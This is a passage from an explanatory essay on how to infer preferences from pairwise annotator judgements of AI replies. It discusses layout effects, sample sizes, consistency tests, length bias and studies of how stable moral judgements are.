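With too little data, the analyst is likely to miss real effects of layout. If each layout has 100 judgements, the 95% interval around 45% runs from about 35% to 55%, so the analyst would know that layout matters, but not that it reverses the majority. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 75% to 70%, the analyst would need about 1,250 judgements per layout.

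Finding out how many annotators change their answer with the layout requires showing both layouts to the same people. If each annotator always gives the same answer in a given layout, the shares of 75% and 45% preferring A mean that between 30% and 80% of them would switch. At the low end, 45% prefer A in both layouts and 25% prefer B in both, so most people would keep the same ranking even though the majority preference reverses.

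A company that will use only the first layout can use the 75% figure to predict choices in that layout. If it will use both layouts, it should keep layout in the model. To call A the preferred reply, it needs a reason to discount the second layout that is independent of the percentages, such as finding that the page cut off A's last paragraph. Without such a reason, it should report both figures without ranking the replies.

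### What failing each test rules out

The layout comparison is one of several tests an analyst can run. The right-hand column of this table covers the hypothetical case where annotators always favour longer replies by the same amount.

| Test | What a failure rules out | Would a constant taste for length pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair again later | A strong and lasting preference | Yes |
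| Swap the order of the replies | That only the replies affect the choice | Yes |
| Reword without changing the meaning | That only the content affects the choice | Yes, if the lengths stay the same |
| Check the product rule on sets of three | That one score per reply can reproduce the percentages | Yes |
| Predict judgements in a context left out of the fit | That the model carries over to that context | Yes, if people have the same taste there |
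| Compare with considered judgement or later behaviour | That the quick answer can replace either | Yes, if the taste affects those too |

Someone with a mild preference for A will sometimes pick B, so a single reversal doesn't mean they have failed the repeat test. If they pick A 15 times out of 20, they probably aren't choosing at random, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 4% of the time. For 14 out of 20, the figure is 12%, which is weaker evidence. Few preference datasets show anyone the same pair more than once.

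A failure of the product rule is evidence against a single set of scores, but not necessarily evidence that any person's preferences are inconsistent. As earlier examples showed, a group can break the rule even if every member has a consistent ranking.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that changes in judgements over time are likely a sign of non-attitudes, changes with wording a sign of constructed preferences, and changes with order a sign that people settle for the first acceptable reply. These are reasonable guesses, but a person's judgement can also change over time because the choice is close and they care about both options.

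Most of the tests compare people's judgements with more judgements of the same kind, so they cannot detect a consistent bias. If length adds 0.8 to a reply's score both today and next week, and whether the reply is shown on the left or the right, the bias creates no difference between the repeated judgements. In another example, from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each may answer very consistently, so repeating the comparisons would not reveal that they are answering different questions. A researcher could find this out by interviewing annotators about how they understood the instructions.

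Comparing groups doesn't fully solve the problem either. *A different view on DIF* (2010) examines test questions that are relatively harder for one group than for another. It explains that which questions count as biased depends on which ones the analyst assumes are fair, and that the data may not settle that choice. Similarly, bulleted replies might do better against plain replies in one layout than in another. The same percentages could result from the first layout making bulleted replies more appealing or plain replies less appealing, so the analyst's conclusion depends on which kind of reply they assume the layout doesn't affect.

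Removing everything that looks biased can also increase the overall bias. In the test of mental functioning, some questions favoured English speakers and others favoured Spanish speakers, but the total score was almost unbiased. Removing the most biased questions could have upset that balance. Borsboom adds that the balance does not help an individual patient who receives a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, biases that cancel out across thousands of annotators may leave a usable average but give a personalised system the wrong ranking for many users.

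Later behaviour is the most independent check in the table. The high school seniors' survey answers, for example, predicted their college applications a year ahead. But context can affect later behaviour too. Someone who picks long replies because they look thorough may subscribe to the service that writes them for the same reason. Researchers would learn more about what causes the choice from an experiment that improves a reply's accuracy while keeping its length fixed. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden recommend this general approach of studying how an attribute produces the answers rather than how the answers correlate with other things.

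### A fact, a matter of length and a moral dispute

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and one reply is Canberra while the other is Sydney. People who know the answer will still pick Canberra next week, whichever reply comes first and under any sensible wording, so a modest number of judgements is enough to infer a ranking. But we can't infer how much more they value the right answer. The fitted gap is 4.6 if annotators pick Canberra 99% of the time and 6.9 if they pick it 99.9% of the time, and that difference measures only how often people misclick.

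A group that wrongly believes Sydney is Australia's capital would pass the same consistency tests. These people presumably want to choose the correct answer, so a ranking inferred from their choices would misstate their preferences. Checking an atlas would reveal the mistake, but collecting more judgements from the same people wouldn't.

People may have no fixed preference between brevity and detail to infer. A three-line reply about a leaking tap is better when water is spreading across the floor, but a full page is better for someone planning a weekend repair. Carlson and Bond distinguish the environment, which should affect a choice, from irrelevant context, which shouldn't. For example, people reasonably want a cold drink on a hot day and a hot drink on a cold one. Urgency is part of the environment in this sense, while the font size of the long reply is irrelevant context.

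If the 75% came from urgent users and the 45% from unhurried ones, the reversal would not be an inconsistency. The analyst should keep urgency in the model and give each situation its own score gap. If a system can't determine which situation a user is in, it should report a range from 45% to 75%, or an average that states the assumed mix of users. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A in 75% of contexts can count as a weak preference worth training on, provided that the variation comes from considerations such as urgency and not from wording or order. That percentage still depends on which contexts the analyst includes and how often each occurs.

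Preferences are harder to infer from contested moral judgements, though people make these judgements more consistently than one might expect. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. In the larger of two studies, participants saw six pairs twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the order of the patients and features varied. The analysis covered the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

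On three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Someone flipping a coin 20 times would average about 59% on this measure, because it counts whichever answer came up more often. One of the controversial pairs split 53 to 47 across the group, but individuals still gave their usual answer 86% of the time. The pooled score gap of 0.12 for that pair therefore reflects disagreement between people who mostly had fairly steady views, rather than indifference about which patient got the kidney.

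People answered less consistently when the two patients were nearly equal under the weights they seemed to give each feature. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, so carelessness is probably not the main explanation. In these close cases, an analyst should report no clear preference.

One session is also a weak basis for predicting what the same person would say about other patients. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and applied it to every possible pair of patients. Two simple models of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average. Models of a simulated person who followed a perfectly consistent rule agreed on only 89%, so much of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only about 60 answers. People's changing answers probably account for some of the remaining six points.

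*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) found similar instability with harder questions. It asked 288 people whether someone should cause one death to save five others in each of six scenarios, then asked them again about a week later. 14% of the ratings crossed from "should" to "should not" or back, and 54% of people did this for at least one scenario. People who had changed once were more likely to change again the following week, whereas most of the new ratings should have lasted if people had changed their minds for good reasons. Those who reported changing their minds after thinking about or discussing the scenarios accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

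An analyst can still infer that a person favours giving a kidney to one patient over another if the person gives the same answer when the question is repeated, reordered and reworded. The choice alone doesn't show what the person values, because one person may pick a patient for the sake of an elderly parent and another may pick the same patient for the extra years of life. For the group, the analyst can report how many people favour each patient, but a 53% majority doesn't amount to a shared preference or settle who should get the kidney.
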